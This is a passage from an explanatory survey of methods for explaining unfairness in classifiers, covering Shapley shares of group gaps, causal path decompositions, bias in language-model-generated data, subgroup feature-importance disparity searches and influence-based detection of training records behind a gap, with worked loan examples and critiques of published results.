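Neither figure for education is significantly different from zero. The two rules give every other feature the same sign, but age's contribution is almost twice as large under equal surplus. The Shapley value is the best known of these rules, but an analyst who prefers another will report a contribution of a different size for the same feature.

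Marital status narrows the gap here, but in Begley and colleagues' experiment it was one of the main causes of the demographic parity difference. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different measures of unfairness and their model had more features than the one here. The claim that marital status causes unfairness in Adult therefore does not hold for every measure.

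Separate shares for each group can also show who would lose from a correction. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the example of a feature that raises acceptance for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap but lower acceptance for both groups. If a feature instead helps men and hurts women, reducing its role would raise women's acceptance.

### Cancellation

Shares can be positive or negative, so large ones can cancel out. In the insurance example, Ghosh and colleagues changed the decision tree so that less fit applicants needed a lower income than before. This helped elderly people, who tended to be less fit but had higher incomes. The gap fell from 0.53 to 0.001. Fitness still contributed 0.322, and the combination of fitness and income 0.070, but income now contributed −0.388.

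Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure how much of this is going on. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between groups in feature $k$'s contribution, the cancellation ratio is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k \Delta_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|\Delta_k\right|}$$

It is 0 if all the contributions have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It would be 0 for the original insurance tree and about 0.995 for the changed one.

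They added a penalty for differences in individual contributions when applying three existing fairness corrections to models that diagnose skin cancer and glaucoma from images. Cancellation ratios fell from 0.63–0.83 to 0.29–0.46. The gaps in error rates also fell, by 9% to 39%, with almost no change in accuracy. Some of the reduction in these gaps may come from having more settings to choose from, because the researchers picked the best setting using the test data, and each combined method had 25 settings while the correction alone had 5.

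Cancellation is not always a fault. Suppose the lender started approving B's high earners at 0.8 and its low earners at 0.6, while A's rates stayed at 0.8 and 0.4. Both groups would have 64 approvals, so the gap would be zero, with income contributing 0.12 and group −0.12. A supporter of affirmative action might have intended this, to make up for unequal schools. An opponent would object that low earners from A are now approved less often than low earners from B. With the shares, both can debate the separate contributions of income and group, which a gap of zero doesn't show.

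In the SHAP simulation, cancellation is harder to defend. The under-reported job histories made women look riskier, and the shopping score made them look safer. Women who did not shop at that brand got only the penalty, so their credit scores were lower than they should have been.

### Filling in the absent features

Giving people random values for some features can create people who could not exist. In Adult, the calculation may combine the sex "female" with the relationship "husband", or "never married" with "wife". The network's training data contain almost no such people, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but those predictions still affect each feature's share of the gap. Sex, marital status and relationship matter most in Begley and colleagues' results, and they are also the features most likely to produce impossible combinations.

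In a footnote, Begley and colleagues accept that it would be more natural to fill in absent features from people who resemble the applicant on the features she keeps. This avoids impossible combinations of features but changes the result. If the lender's high earners are assigned a group drawn only from high earners, three-quarters of them will be in A. If B's applicants are assigned incomes drawn only from B, their approval rate is the same as B's actual rate.

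| Absent values come from | Gap from income alone | Gap from group alone | Income's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Similar applicants | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Group's share rises because group now gets some credit for what it reveals about income. This happens even if the software doesn't use group. If the software used only income, and approved high and low earners at the lender's overall rates for each, the gap would be 0.20. Filling in from all applicants would attribute the whole gap to income, which is correct as a description of what the software uses. Filling in from similar applicants would split the gap equally between income and group. An auditor looking for proxies might prefer the second result, but it would not be evidence that the lender used group.

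Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, avoid filling in values by retraining the model on each subset of features. They also calculate the shares for different decision thresholds, because a feature that matters at one cut-off may not matter at another. The loan example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose software learns the approval rates in the table and approves everyone whose predicted probability reaches a cut-off:

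| Cut-off | Gap | Income's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At 0.50, the software approves all high earners and no low earners, whatever their group. Yet the share assigned to group is larger than the whole gap, because the Shapley value's average includes a model trained on group alone, which would approve everyone in A and nobody in B. With retraining, the shares therefore partly describe models the lender does not use.

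### Shares and causes

Even if income itself affects approval, the amount by which equal incomes would shrink the gap depends on which group's approval rates the lender applies to B. The gap would shrink by 0.20 under B's rates and by 0.16 under A's. Income's share of 0.18 is the average of the two, and no single policy need produce that reduction.

The Shapley formula also cannot detect an omitted cause such as debt, because it uses only the model's predictions and the recorded features. It treats income and group as separate players, although belonging to B may be part of the reason for a low income. Methods that divide a gap among causal paths address this, but they need assumptions about what causes what. SHAP's *Topical Overviews* include an article warning readers to be careful when they look for causes in predictive models.

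Researchers nevertheless use shares to decide what to change. Pelegrina and colleagues remove features that contribute heavily to unfairness, and Mehrabi and colleagues reduce the weights of such features in a trained model. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to choose which values in the training data to modify. Each correction needs its own test on new data, because a retrained model can rely more on other features, as Begley and colleagues' network did when it stopped using sex.

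## Tracing a gap along causal paths

Unlike the Shapley method, a causal decomposition starts with assumptions about which variables affect which others, and divides the gap among the causal paths from group membership to the decision.

Analysts write these assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may affect the second. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an effect, while a drawn arrow allows the effect to be zero. The standard fairness model, a template from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), saves the analyst from drawing every arrow. The analyst only sorts the features into mediators, which the protected attribute may influence, and confounders, which it does not influence but which may share a cause with it.

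Their main example is admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their simplified version, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while other departments admit 10%. Staff don't consider gender, so the whole gap comes from the choice of department. The gap would be the same at a university where men and women chose the same departments but staff favoured men by 14 points. An analyst could tell these two universities apart by comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department. In other cases, even the full dataset is not enough to tell the possible causes apart.

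### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the outcome, as when a loan officer rejects someone for being from B. An indirect effect runs through a mediator. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that a spurious effect comes from something that influences both group and outcome, and that therefore precedes the protected attribute in the causal order.

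Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, gave formulas for the three effects that add up to the whole gap. Let $W$ be the mediators. $Y_A$ is the decision an applicant would get if she belonged to A, with her mediators changing to match. $Y_{A,W_B}$ is the decision she would get if the lender treated her as a member of A but her mediators stayed as they are in B. With the signs arranged so that everything adds, the gap is

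$$\underbrace{E[Y_A \mid A]-E[Y_A \mid B]}_{\text{spurious}} + \underbrace{E[Y_A \mid B]-E[Y_{A,W_B} \mid B]}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{A,W_B} \mid B]-E[Y_B \mid B]}_{\text{direct}}$$

The middle terms cancel, leaving A's actual approval rate minus B's.

### Two diagrams for one loan table

Suppose first that employers pay members of B less, so group affects income and income is a mediator. If B's applicants had belonged to A all along, they would have had A's incomes and A's approval rate of 0.64.

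Now suppose B is a religious community concentrated in a region with few jobs. Growing up there makes a person more likely to belong to B and more likely to have a low income, but people from the same region earn the same regardless of religion. Income is therefore a confounder. If B's applicants had belonged to A, their incomes would have been just as low, and the lender would have approved 48% of them.

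| | Group affects income | Group and income share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| B's actual approval rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B's rate if the lender treated them as A | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B's rate if they had belonged to A all along | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| A's actual approval rate | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Direct effect** | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Indirect effect** | 0.16 | 0 |
| **Spurious effect** | 0 | 0.16 |

Both stories produce exactly the same loan table, so an analyst who has only the table can't tell whether the 0.16 is indirect or spurious, even with a million more applicants. If both stories are partly true, the 0.16 is part indirect and part spurious, in unknown proportions. To divide it, she needs knowledge from outside the table, such as a study of how employers set pay.

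The causal version also depends on the choice of reference group. The direct effect of 0.18 is the unexplained part of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with A as the reference. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second formula that starts from A's applicants. With that formula, the direct effect is 0.14 and the rest of the gap is 0.20.

### Who should change what

The direct effect comes from the lender's own decisions if income is the only other thing its officers consider. Plečko and Bareinboim connect it with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, under which a claimant argues that a similar person outside the group would have fared better. The other two effects correspond to disparate impact, where a neutral practice has unequal results but may still be lawful if the business needs it. If a court accepts income as necessary for lending but rejects some other feature, the analyst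 can add up the effects along the paths the court has not accepted.

The difference between indirect and spurious effects matters more for people outside the bank. If employers underpay members of B, ending that pay discrimination would raise B's incomes and could remove the 0.16. If the cause is instead a region with few jobs, the remedy is to bring work there, which would also help members of A who live in the region.

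A spurious effect can still be unfair. Zhang and Bareinboim put redlining in this category. A bank that redlines refuses people from certain areas, which differ in their racial make-up, and it can do this without looking at anyone's race.

### Sharing a gap among paths

When a dataset has many features, an "indirect" effect may combine dozens of causal paths. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, attribute a share of the gap to each path. They point out that minorities in the US may have fared worse with COVID-19 because of low incomes or because of poor access to food. Both can limit access to care, but they call for different policies.

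Pan and colleagues' method starts from a causal diagram, which the analyst either takes from experts or learns from the data. Learning algorithms test which features remain correlated when others are held fixed. This often reveals that two features are linked but not which one affects the other. In that case, the method merges features where necessary and treats them as one.

The program next lists every path from the protected attribute to the prediction, leaving out any path on which two arrows meet head to head. For example, group and lottery wins may both affect income, but that doesn't make them related. Paths that begin with an arrow into the protected attribute stay on the list, so spurious effects count too. Earlier path methods left these out, and their shares did not add up to the gap.

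To calculate the shares, the researchers use regressions to predict each feature from the features that precede it, and keep the part of each person's value that the regression does not predict. They can then rebuild a person's features using her real group on some paths and a randomly chosen group on the rest. A path's share is the change in the gap when the real group replaces the random one on that path, averaged over every order in which the paths can be switched, as with Shapley values.

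On simulated data with known shares, the new method's typical error was 6% to 10% of the size of the true shares, compared with 7% to 20% for an existing path method. The true shares are unknown in real data, but one can check whether the estimated shares add up to the gap. On Adult, the new method's total was off by 7% to 10%, and the existing method's by 23% to 29%. On COMPAS, the new method's total was off by 6% to 15%, and the existing method's by 59% to 66%.

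The third real dataset was a US nutrition survey of 14,704 people, in which the models predicted who would survive for 15 years. These are some of the main paths:

| Dataset and gap | Path to the prediction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income, men minus women | Sex → marital status | 0.116 |
| | Sex → working hours | 0.024 |
| | Sex → marital status → relationship | −0.031 |
| COMPAS: no reoffending, white minus others | Race → age | 0.109 |
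| | Race → previous offences | 0.066 |
| | Race → age → previous offences | −0.017 |
| Nutrition: survival, white minus others | Race → poverty and food aid | 0.032 |
| | Race → blood pressure | 0.013 |
| | Race → blood cell counts | −0.008 |

There are no direct paths because the models did not take sex or race as inputs.

The arrows in the causal graph may not all represent real causal effects. Marital status can carry so much of the gap in Adult only if the men in the data are married much more often than the women. In the whole population, about as many men as women are married. Much of this path therefore probably reflects who was included in the dataset, and describing it as "sex affects marital status" is misleading.

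### Penalising chosen paths

Pan and colleagues also use the shares to correct a model. They calculate what each path $p$ contributes to accuracy, $\Psi(p)$, and to the gap, $\Phi(p)$, and look for the set of paths $T$ with the lowest score:

$$-\sum_{p \in T} \Psi(p) + \lambda \left|\sum_{p \in T} \Phi(p)\right|$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on closing the gap. The program removes one path at a time and keeps the best set it finds. Unlike most corrections, this one lists the paths it removed.

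On COMPAS and the nutrition data, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than two existing corrections. It helped less on Adult, where most of the gap came from the marital-status path and removing that path lowered both the gap and the accuracy.

On the nutrition data at a moderate $\lambda$, the program kept the path through poverty and, oddly, the path through blood cell counts, which did almost nothing for accuracy. It kept the second path because that path's negative share of the gap offset part of the poverty path's share. An auditor who objected to the poverty path would still find it in the model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this offsetting as a weakness of measuring unfairness with a single gap.

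Constraining some causal paths can also change paths that nobody objected to. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, fitted a simple linear model under constraints from earlier work on causal fairness. The constraints targeted only the paths the analyst considered unfair, but they also changed the coefficients on other arrows, by amounts that depended on the constraint.

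The same thing happens with the lender. If a developer refits the additive regression of approvals without group, the income coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.51. It now absorbs part of the effect of group, which puts low earners in both groups at a greater disadvantage. She could instead fit the model with group included and then drop the group term, which leaves the income coefficient at 0.44. Tang and colleagues discuss this simple remedy but note that it does not carry over to neural networks, which have no separate set of parameters for each path.

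### An automated analysis of Adult

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, software that automatically estimates the three effects and passes the numbers to a language model, which writes a report. The user supplies the data and specifies which columns are the outcome, the protected attribute, the mediators and the confounders.

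They ran it twice on a newer version of the Adult data, to explain why more women than men have incomes below 50,000 dollars:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap | About 0.19 | 0.174 |
| Direct effect | About 0.16 | −0.005 |
| Indirect and spurious effects | About 0.03 | 0.179 |

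The two analyses cover the same people and differ only in the choice of columns. In the first, most of the gap appears to be a direct effect of gender. In the second, the direct effect is almost zero and 97% of the gap is spurious, nearly all of it because of the relationship column. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination.

The second result is hard to believe. Sex must influence the relationship column, since its values include husband and wife. The formula also compares men and women with the same relationship, which requires an estimate of the share of female husbands who have low incomes. FairMind adds an artificial count to every possible combination, so its estimate for a combination with no people in it is pulled to 50%. The added counts may also be why the gap itself shrank between the analyses, although the gap depends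 only on gender and income.

In the first result, "direct" means only "not through education or working hours". The direct effect therefore includes the effects of occupation, experience, time out of work to raise children and everything else left out of the diagram, as does the unexplained part of an ordinary decomposition. The label also doesn't record a single decision, since thousands of employers and the workers themselves helped determine who earned over 50,000 dollars. A direct effect of 16 points is therefore not evidence that anyone treated women worse by that amount.

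A direct effect can mean more when the outcome comes from a known decision-maker. If a lender's software takes only income and group as inputs, a direct effect of group means that the software uses group. To conclude the same about human loan officers, the analyst would have to know everything they saw.

### Hidden causes and bounds

The formulas also assume that the variables have no unrecorded common causes. Suppose employers underpay B, and unrecorded illness lowers some people's incomes in both groups and leaves them with debts that the officers can see. Low earners from A are then more likely to be ill and in debt than low earners from B, who are more often healthy but underpaid. Comparing the two groups at equal incomes therefore makes the penalty for belonging to B look smaller than it is.

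One response is to report a range instead of a single number. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) first run an algorithm that finds diagrams compatible with the data, including diagrams with hidden causes, and discard those that conflict with common knowledge. Their program then draws thousands of complete causal models that could have produced the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range containing 95% of the results. A hidden cause could in principle take infinitely many values, but they prove that a limited number is enough, such as 17 for four yes-or-no variables that all share hidden causes.

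In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects. The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 as high:

| Comparison | Gap in high scores | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Men minus women | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

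The ranges for sex are too wide to show the direction of either effect. A single estimate would have hidden this uncertainty.

The narrow range for race is less informative than it looks. The zeros are assumed rather than estimated, because the chosen diagram has no path of arrows from race to the score. The spurious effect therefore has to account for the whole gap, and its range reflects little more than uncertainty about the gap's size. Rho and colleagues accept that their findings depend on the diagram being right.

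Other researchers have drawn different causal diagrams for COMPAS. Plečko and Bareinboim let race influence previous offences and treat age as a confounder. Pan and colleagues also include a path from race to previous offences, but their largest path runs from race through age. The same racial gap is therefore entirely spurious in one diagram and largely due to age and criminal record in another. The bounds allow for hidden causes within a diagram, but readers would need results for several diagrams to know how much depends on the choice of diagram.

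Rho and colleagues think the spurious effect can be harmful. If a hidden cause is the area where someone lives, a scoring system could infer the area from other answers and use it against Black defendants.

### Comparing a generative model with the world

A conventional lending model predicts only the decision and takes applicants' incomes and schooling as given. A language model asked to describe an applicant also makes up the income and schooling, and it may link them to race in ways that don't hold in the real world. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) therefore calculates each effect twice, once from survey data and once from data the model generates.

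The language model replaces the survey data in stages. It first generates only the outcome for real respondents, then the mediators as well, and finally all the variables. In the second stage, for example, the researcher gives the model a respondent's race, sex and age and asks for a story that mentions the person's education, income and whether they smoke marijuana every month. Another language model then extracts the answers from the story. Comparing the stages shows whether a bias comes from how the model generates the outcome or from how it generates education and income.

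Plečko tested ten models with downloadable weights against three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 respondents from each. Two cases stood out. The figures are percentage points, and a positive number means that Black and Hispanic people have the higher rate:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, survey | −3.8 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Monthly marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | +4.3 | −0.4 | +6.7 |
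| Diabetes, survey | +5.7 | +2.7 | −5.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic people use marijuana less than white people of the same age, sex, education and income. Google's Gemma portrays them as using it more, which matches a stereotype. Alibaba's Qwen reverses the survey's pattern for diabetes, so a health service that relied on Qwen might underestimate the risk for minority patients.

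Depending on the model, the models reversed 7% to 44% of the effects that put the minority group or women at a disadvantage in the surveys, and exaggerated 15% to 44% of them. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, although ten models are too few to rule out such a similarity.

A person still has to draw the causal diagram, and the survey figures are imperfect. If one group is less willing to admit to using drugs, that difference would appear as a direct effect. But the comparison does not depend entirely on the causal interpretation, because Plečko applies the same formula to both sets of data. A reversed sign therefore shows that the model's pattern differs from the survey's, even if neither "direct effect" is really direct.

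### Can race or sex be a cause?

Every formula in this section depends on what would have happened to an applicant from B if she had belonged to A. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland, whose slogan was "no causation without manipulation", argued that attributes such as race and sex cannot be causes in this sense, because nobody could change them in an experiment.

The loan table illustrates this problem. If A and B are races, the 0.64 in the first column depends on what B's applicants would have earned had they been of another race. It is unclear whether they would have had the same parents or grown up in the same street. Different answers lead to different incomes, and no experiment would show which is right.

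Some critics, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, object more fundamentally that where people live and how others treat them are part of what race is, rather than effects of a trait that exists first. On this view, an analyst who changes race in a causal diagram while holding neighbourhood and schooling fixed removes much of what they meant to study.

A common reply is to change how the decision-maker perceives the person rather than changing the person. An experimenter can put a different name on a CV, and a developer can change the group column in an application. This gives the direct effect a clear meaning, and audits of language models already work this way. It does not help with indirect effects, because the applicant's income is already fixed when the officer sees the application.

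Another reply, from Zhang and Bareinboim, is that fairness analysis is about how natural differences in the protected attribute relate to outcomes, not about what would happen if somebody controlled it. That is a good reason to include spurious effects, which an experiment would remove. But it doesn't answer Holland, because their formulas still contain the decision that applicants from B would have received as members of A.

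A third approach is to intervene on the mediators. Jackson and VanderWeele asked how much a gap would shrink if a policy equalised test scores or childhood circumstances, a question that doesn't involve changing anyone's race. The lender could likewise ask what would happen if B had A's incomes. The answer still depends on whether income itself affects approval, but not on whether B's low incomes are an indirect or a spurious effect of group.

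## Finding the subgroups and records behind a gap

Regression coefficients, Shapley shares and direct effects usually average over a whole group, and the average may not match anyone in it. The lender approves 40% of low earners from A and 20% of low earners from B. Suppose it has two branches, and half of B's 80 low earners applied at each. The north branch approved 16 of its 40, the same rate as for A's low earners, and the south branch approved none. A regression on income and group would show a penalty of 0.2 for low earners from B, but compared with A's 40% rate, the penalty was zero at the north branch and 0.4 at the south branch.

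The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gave a related example in 2015. Suppose people steer bright students in a minority group into mathematics, while bright students in the majority go into finance. A recruiter who looks for finance students will find most of the bright students if the minority is small, but will miss those in the minority, because studying finance indicates ability on average but not within that group.

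In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) use "data bias investigation" to mean an inquiry into where the bias in training data comes from and which subgroups it affects. Their program looks for a subgroup in which some feature matters much more, or much less, than in the data as a whole. The analyst might then fit a separate model for the subgroup, drop the feature, or find out how it was collected.

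### Feature importance disparity

The method needs a trained model and a measure that assigns each feature $j$ an importance $F_j(x)$ for each person $x$, such as a SHAP score, which is a feature's Shapley share of one person's prediction. Let $g(x)$ be 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. (It can also be a fraction, for example 0.5 for a person of mixed race.) With $n$ people in the data, the average feature importance disparity is

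$$\left|\frac{\sum_x g(x)F_j(x)}{\sum_x g(x)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x F_j(x)\right|$$

This is the difference between the feature's average importance in the subgroup and its average importance overall.

The disparity can be large even if the model uses the feature the same way for everyone. In the additive regression of the lender's approvals, a high income adds 0.44 in both groups. SHAP compares each applicant with the average applicant, so a high income contributes 0.264 and a low income −0.176. These contributions average zero over all 200 applicants but −0.088 in B, where 80% have low incomes. Income has a disparity of 0.088 in B only because B has fewer high earners.

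In US census data, Chang, Fishman and Neel found a subgroup for which age was on average 225 times more important than for the whole population. This result is less striking given that the population average was −0.0007, because dividing by a number so close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. One COMPAS result is also less striking, because the subgroup with the largest disparity for age was mainly young people. The researchers accept that a disparity may partly reflect a correlation between the feature and the characteristics that define the subgroup, and that a large disparity does not necessarily mean the model is unfair.

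### The search as a two-player game

An analyst could check every subgroup defined by one characteristic, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 16 yes-or-no characteristics, a definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, subgroups. The program defines subgroups more flexibly. It gives each protected characteristic a weight, adds up each person's weights, and includes everyone whose total is above zero.

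For each feature, the program looks for the subgroup with the highest or lowest total importance within a range of sizes, such as 5% to 10% of the data. Let $|g|$ be the subgroup's share of the data, and $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_U$ the limits on that share. The program treats the search as a game between two imaginary players, over the quantity

$$\sum_x g(x)F_j(x) - \lambda_L(\alpha_L - |g|) - \lambda_U(|g| - \alpha_U)$$

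One player chooses the subgroup $g$ to make this as large as possible. The other chooses the penalties $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_U$, which cannot be negative, to make it as small as possible. If the chosen subgroup covers 30% of the data and the limit is 10%, the penalty player raises $\lambda_U$. The higher penalty subtracts more for each extra member, so the next subgroup is smaller. The game continues until neither player can gain much by changing strategy.

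Chang, Fishman and Neel prove that the average of the subgroups chosen over many rounds comes as close as desired to the best possible result. The proof assumes that the subgroup player finds the best subgroup in every round, but the program uses linear regression, which may miss it. The program also reports the best single subgroup of the right size instead of an average. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the subgroups an analyst sees.

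### What the search found

They tried the method on four datasets with four importance measures. The first three were SHAP, LIME, which fits a small linear model around each person's prediction, and saliency maps, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a feature changes. They tried saliency maps only on COMPAS. The fourth measure compares a feature's linear regression coefficient in the subgroup with its coefficient overall. This measure isn't a sum over individuals, so they could not use the game and searched for the subgroup with a general-purpose optimiser instead.

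These are the largest disparities they found with SHAP:

| Dataset | People | Outcome | Feature | Average overall | Average in subgroup | Subgroup's share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese pupils | 395 | Maths grade | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | New arrest within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| Bank marketing | 30,488 | Customer signs up | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% |
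| Michigan census data | 50,008 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

In about half of the comparisons, a combination of characteristics gave a larger disparity than any single characteristic. Many of the subgroups also differed from the whole population on ordinary fairness measures, though not always for the worse. For example, the census subgroup in the table received favourable predictions 17 percentage points more often than average.

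The main example is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained to predict new arrests in COMPAS. Previous offences mattered much more in a subgroup of about 9% of the training data. The rule for this subgroup gave the largest weights to Native American and African American men. The forest was only about 1% less accurate for the subgroup than overall, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. A separate model for the subgroup cut the false positive rate by 7.5%, raised accuracy by 7% and more than halved the disparity. Dropping previous offences from the model for everyone moderately improved fairness but made predictions noticeably worse.

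The search therefore found a subgroup that the shared model fitted badly, which comparing error rates would hardly have revealed. But the gains may reflect only a few people. If the researchers measured them on the held-out fifth of the data, the subgroup had about 110 members there, so a gain of 7 percentage points in accuracy is about eight predictions.

The description of the subgroup is also misleading. COMPAS contains only 11 Native Americans, so nearly all of the roughly 440 people in the subgroup must belong to other racial groups. An analyst should count who is in a subgroup before naming it after the features with the largest weights. Chang, Fishman and Neel suggest investigating whether police treat these men differently, since that could distort the records of both previous offences and new arrests.

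### Subgroups that stand out by chance

A search through many subgroups will find some that look badly treated even if nothing is wrong. Suppose the lender records ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts about its applicants, such as whether their house number is even, each true of a random half of them. Any three facts, with an answer to each, define a subgroup. This gives 960 overlapping subgroups, each containing about ten of B's 80 low earners. The lender approved 16 of those 80. The chance that all 16 fall outside a given subgroup is $(7/8)^{16}$, or 12%, so about 110 subgroups will have an approval rate of zero. An analyst who saw only one of them might mistake it for the south branch.

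The usual protection is to search in one part of the data and measure the result in another. Chang, Fishman and Neel do this for all the disparities they report. Disparities based on LIME, SHAP and saliency maps were about as large in the held-out data as in the data searched, while those based on regression coefficients were less stable. However, they then report the largest held-out result across features and size ranges, which brings back some of the exaggeration. The pupils' data are the weakest case, because a subgroup of 2% of the 395 pupils has about eight members, and only half of the pupils were in the test data.

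They also ran the search on 4,000 simulated people whose outcomes had nothing to do with race, sex or age, and the largest disparity was 0.13. When they made one feature matter 50 times as much for older Hispanic people, the largest disparity was 27.1, in a subgroup that included 64% of the people affected. But that disparity was for the column recording Hispanic ethnicity, and the feature they had altered came third, at 1.8.

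### Training records whose removal narrows a gap

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* that feature-based explanations are incomplete. Suppose a model trained on Adult wrongly predicts a low income for an unmarried woman with a degree. SHAP might show that her sex and marital status lowered the prediction, but not why the model learned to use them that way. The developer has to look for the reason in the training data. According to Pradhan and colleagues, Adult gives household income for married people and includes more married men than married women, so a model learns to associate married men with high incomes.

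Their program, Gopher, takes the training data, a model and a measure of the gap. It returns a few readable patterns, such as "women aged 45 or over", that describe records whose removal would shrink the gap. The causal responsibility of a set of records $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{\text{gap} - \text{gap after retraining without } S}{\text{gap}}$$

Suppose a model predicts the lender's approval rates from income and group. If the lender deletes the 40 low earners from B who applied at the south branch, B's remaining low earners have an approval rate of 0.4. After retraining, the model would predict an approval rate of 0.46 across all of B's original applicants, which reduces the gap from 0.34 to 0.18. The 40 records therefore have a responsibility of 0.47. Gopher divides this by their share of the data, here 0.2, to rank small sets with large effects higher.

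Gopher builds patterns by starting with single conditions and joining them. It discards any pattern that covers less than a set share of the records, usually 5%, and keeps a longer pattern only if it has higher responsibility than each of the shorter ones it came from. It also skips patterns that overlap heavily with those already chosen.

Retraining the model for thousands of patterns would take too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of each removal. Deleting one record $z$ from $n$ changes the model's parameters by approximately

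$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the slope of the model's prediction error on that record and $H$ measures how sharply the average error curves as the parameters change. For sets of records, Gopher uses a more elaborate version that allows for similarities among them. The researchers then retrained the models without the reported records to measure the actual effects.

A model trained on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people favoured older applicants. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training records, reduced the gap by 55%. For a model predicting whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped, removing the records that matched the best pattern, 17% of the total, reduced the racial gap by 26%. For a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, the best pattern matched 8% of the records, and removing them reduced the gap between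 men and women by 12%.

These reductions do not show that the records are wrong. In the German data, most of the women aged 45 or over had good credit ratings. Deleting older people with good ratings will narrow a gap that favours older people, whether or not those ratings are correct. The police patterns likewise picked out white people who had not been frisked and members of minorities who had been frisked. Pradhan and colleagues present the patterns as places to look for errors, and suggest combining Gopher with information about where the data came from.

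Gopher can also miss an important pattern. Married people make up about 47% of Adult, and removing them almost eliminated the gap. Pradhan and colleagues say this pattern did not reach the top three because it covers so many records, but by their formula it would score about 2, higher than the top pattern's 1.5. A more likely reason is that Gopher ranks patterns by estimated effects, which were much too low for neural networks.

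Gopher guards against chance findings by requiring a minimum subgroup size and by retraining the model after a removal. Retraining confirms that the removal has the estimated effect on the test data, but Gopher chose the patterns for their effect on that same data. Testing on a third set of people would show whether the effect holds more widely. In one test, the researchers planted corrupted records in the training data. A standard detector of unusual records found none of them. When the researchers grouped similar records and ranked the groups by estimated influence, the top two groups contained almost 70% of the corrupted records.

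### Scoring single records

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, go down to individual records. AIM takes a table with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and gives every record a bias score between 0 and 1. It also lists the records from the other group that account for the score. The score for record $i$ is

$$b_i = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, s_{ij}\, 1[y_j \neq y_i]}{\sum_j c_j\, s_{ij}}$$

where $j$ runs over the other group, $s_{ij}$ is how similar the two people are, and $1[y_j \neq y_i]$ is 1 if their outcomes differ and 0 if they match. The weight $c_j$ is the credibility of record $j$, which is high if similar people in $j$'s own group had the same outcome as $j$. To measure similarity, the user sets limits on how far two comparable people may differ. AIM links all comparable pairs into a network, and treats people as more similar if a random walk along the links from one often reaches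 the other.

Suppose the lender treats applicants with equal incomes as fully similar and all others as not similar at all. A rejected high earner from B is then compared with A's high earners, of whom 48 were approved, with a credibility of 0.8 each, and 12 were rejected, with a credibility of 0.2 each. The score is 38.4 / (38.4 + 2.4), or 0.94. A rejected high earner from A scores 0.84, even though the lender favours A, so a high score alone isn't strong evidence of discrimination. Credibility limits the influence of odd decisions among the comparison records, but it doesn't correct for an odd decision or a clerical error in the record being scored.

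In simulations, Liu and colleagues either gave one group a different standard or reversed the outcomes of a random 10% of its members. AIM classified 97.0% to 99.8% of records correctly as biased or unbiased, though with 10% reversed, a program that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time. On COMPAS, deleting records with high AIM scores reduced several measures of unfairness, while deleting random records did not. This comparison is too easy because AIM deletes only records from one group with one outcome. A better test would delete random records from the same group with the same outcome.

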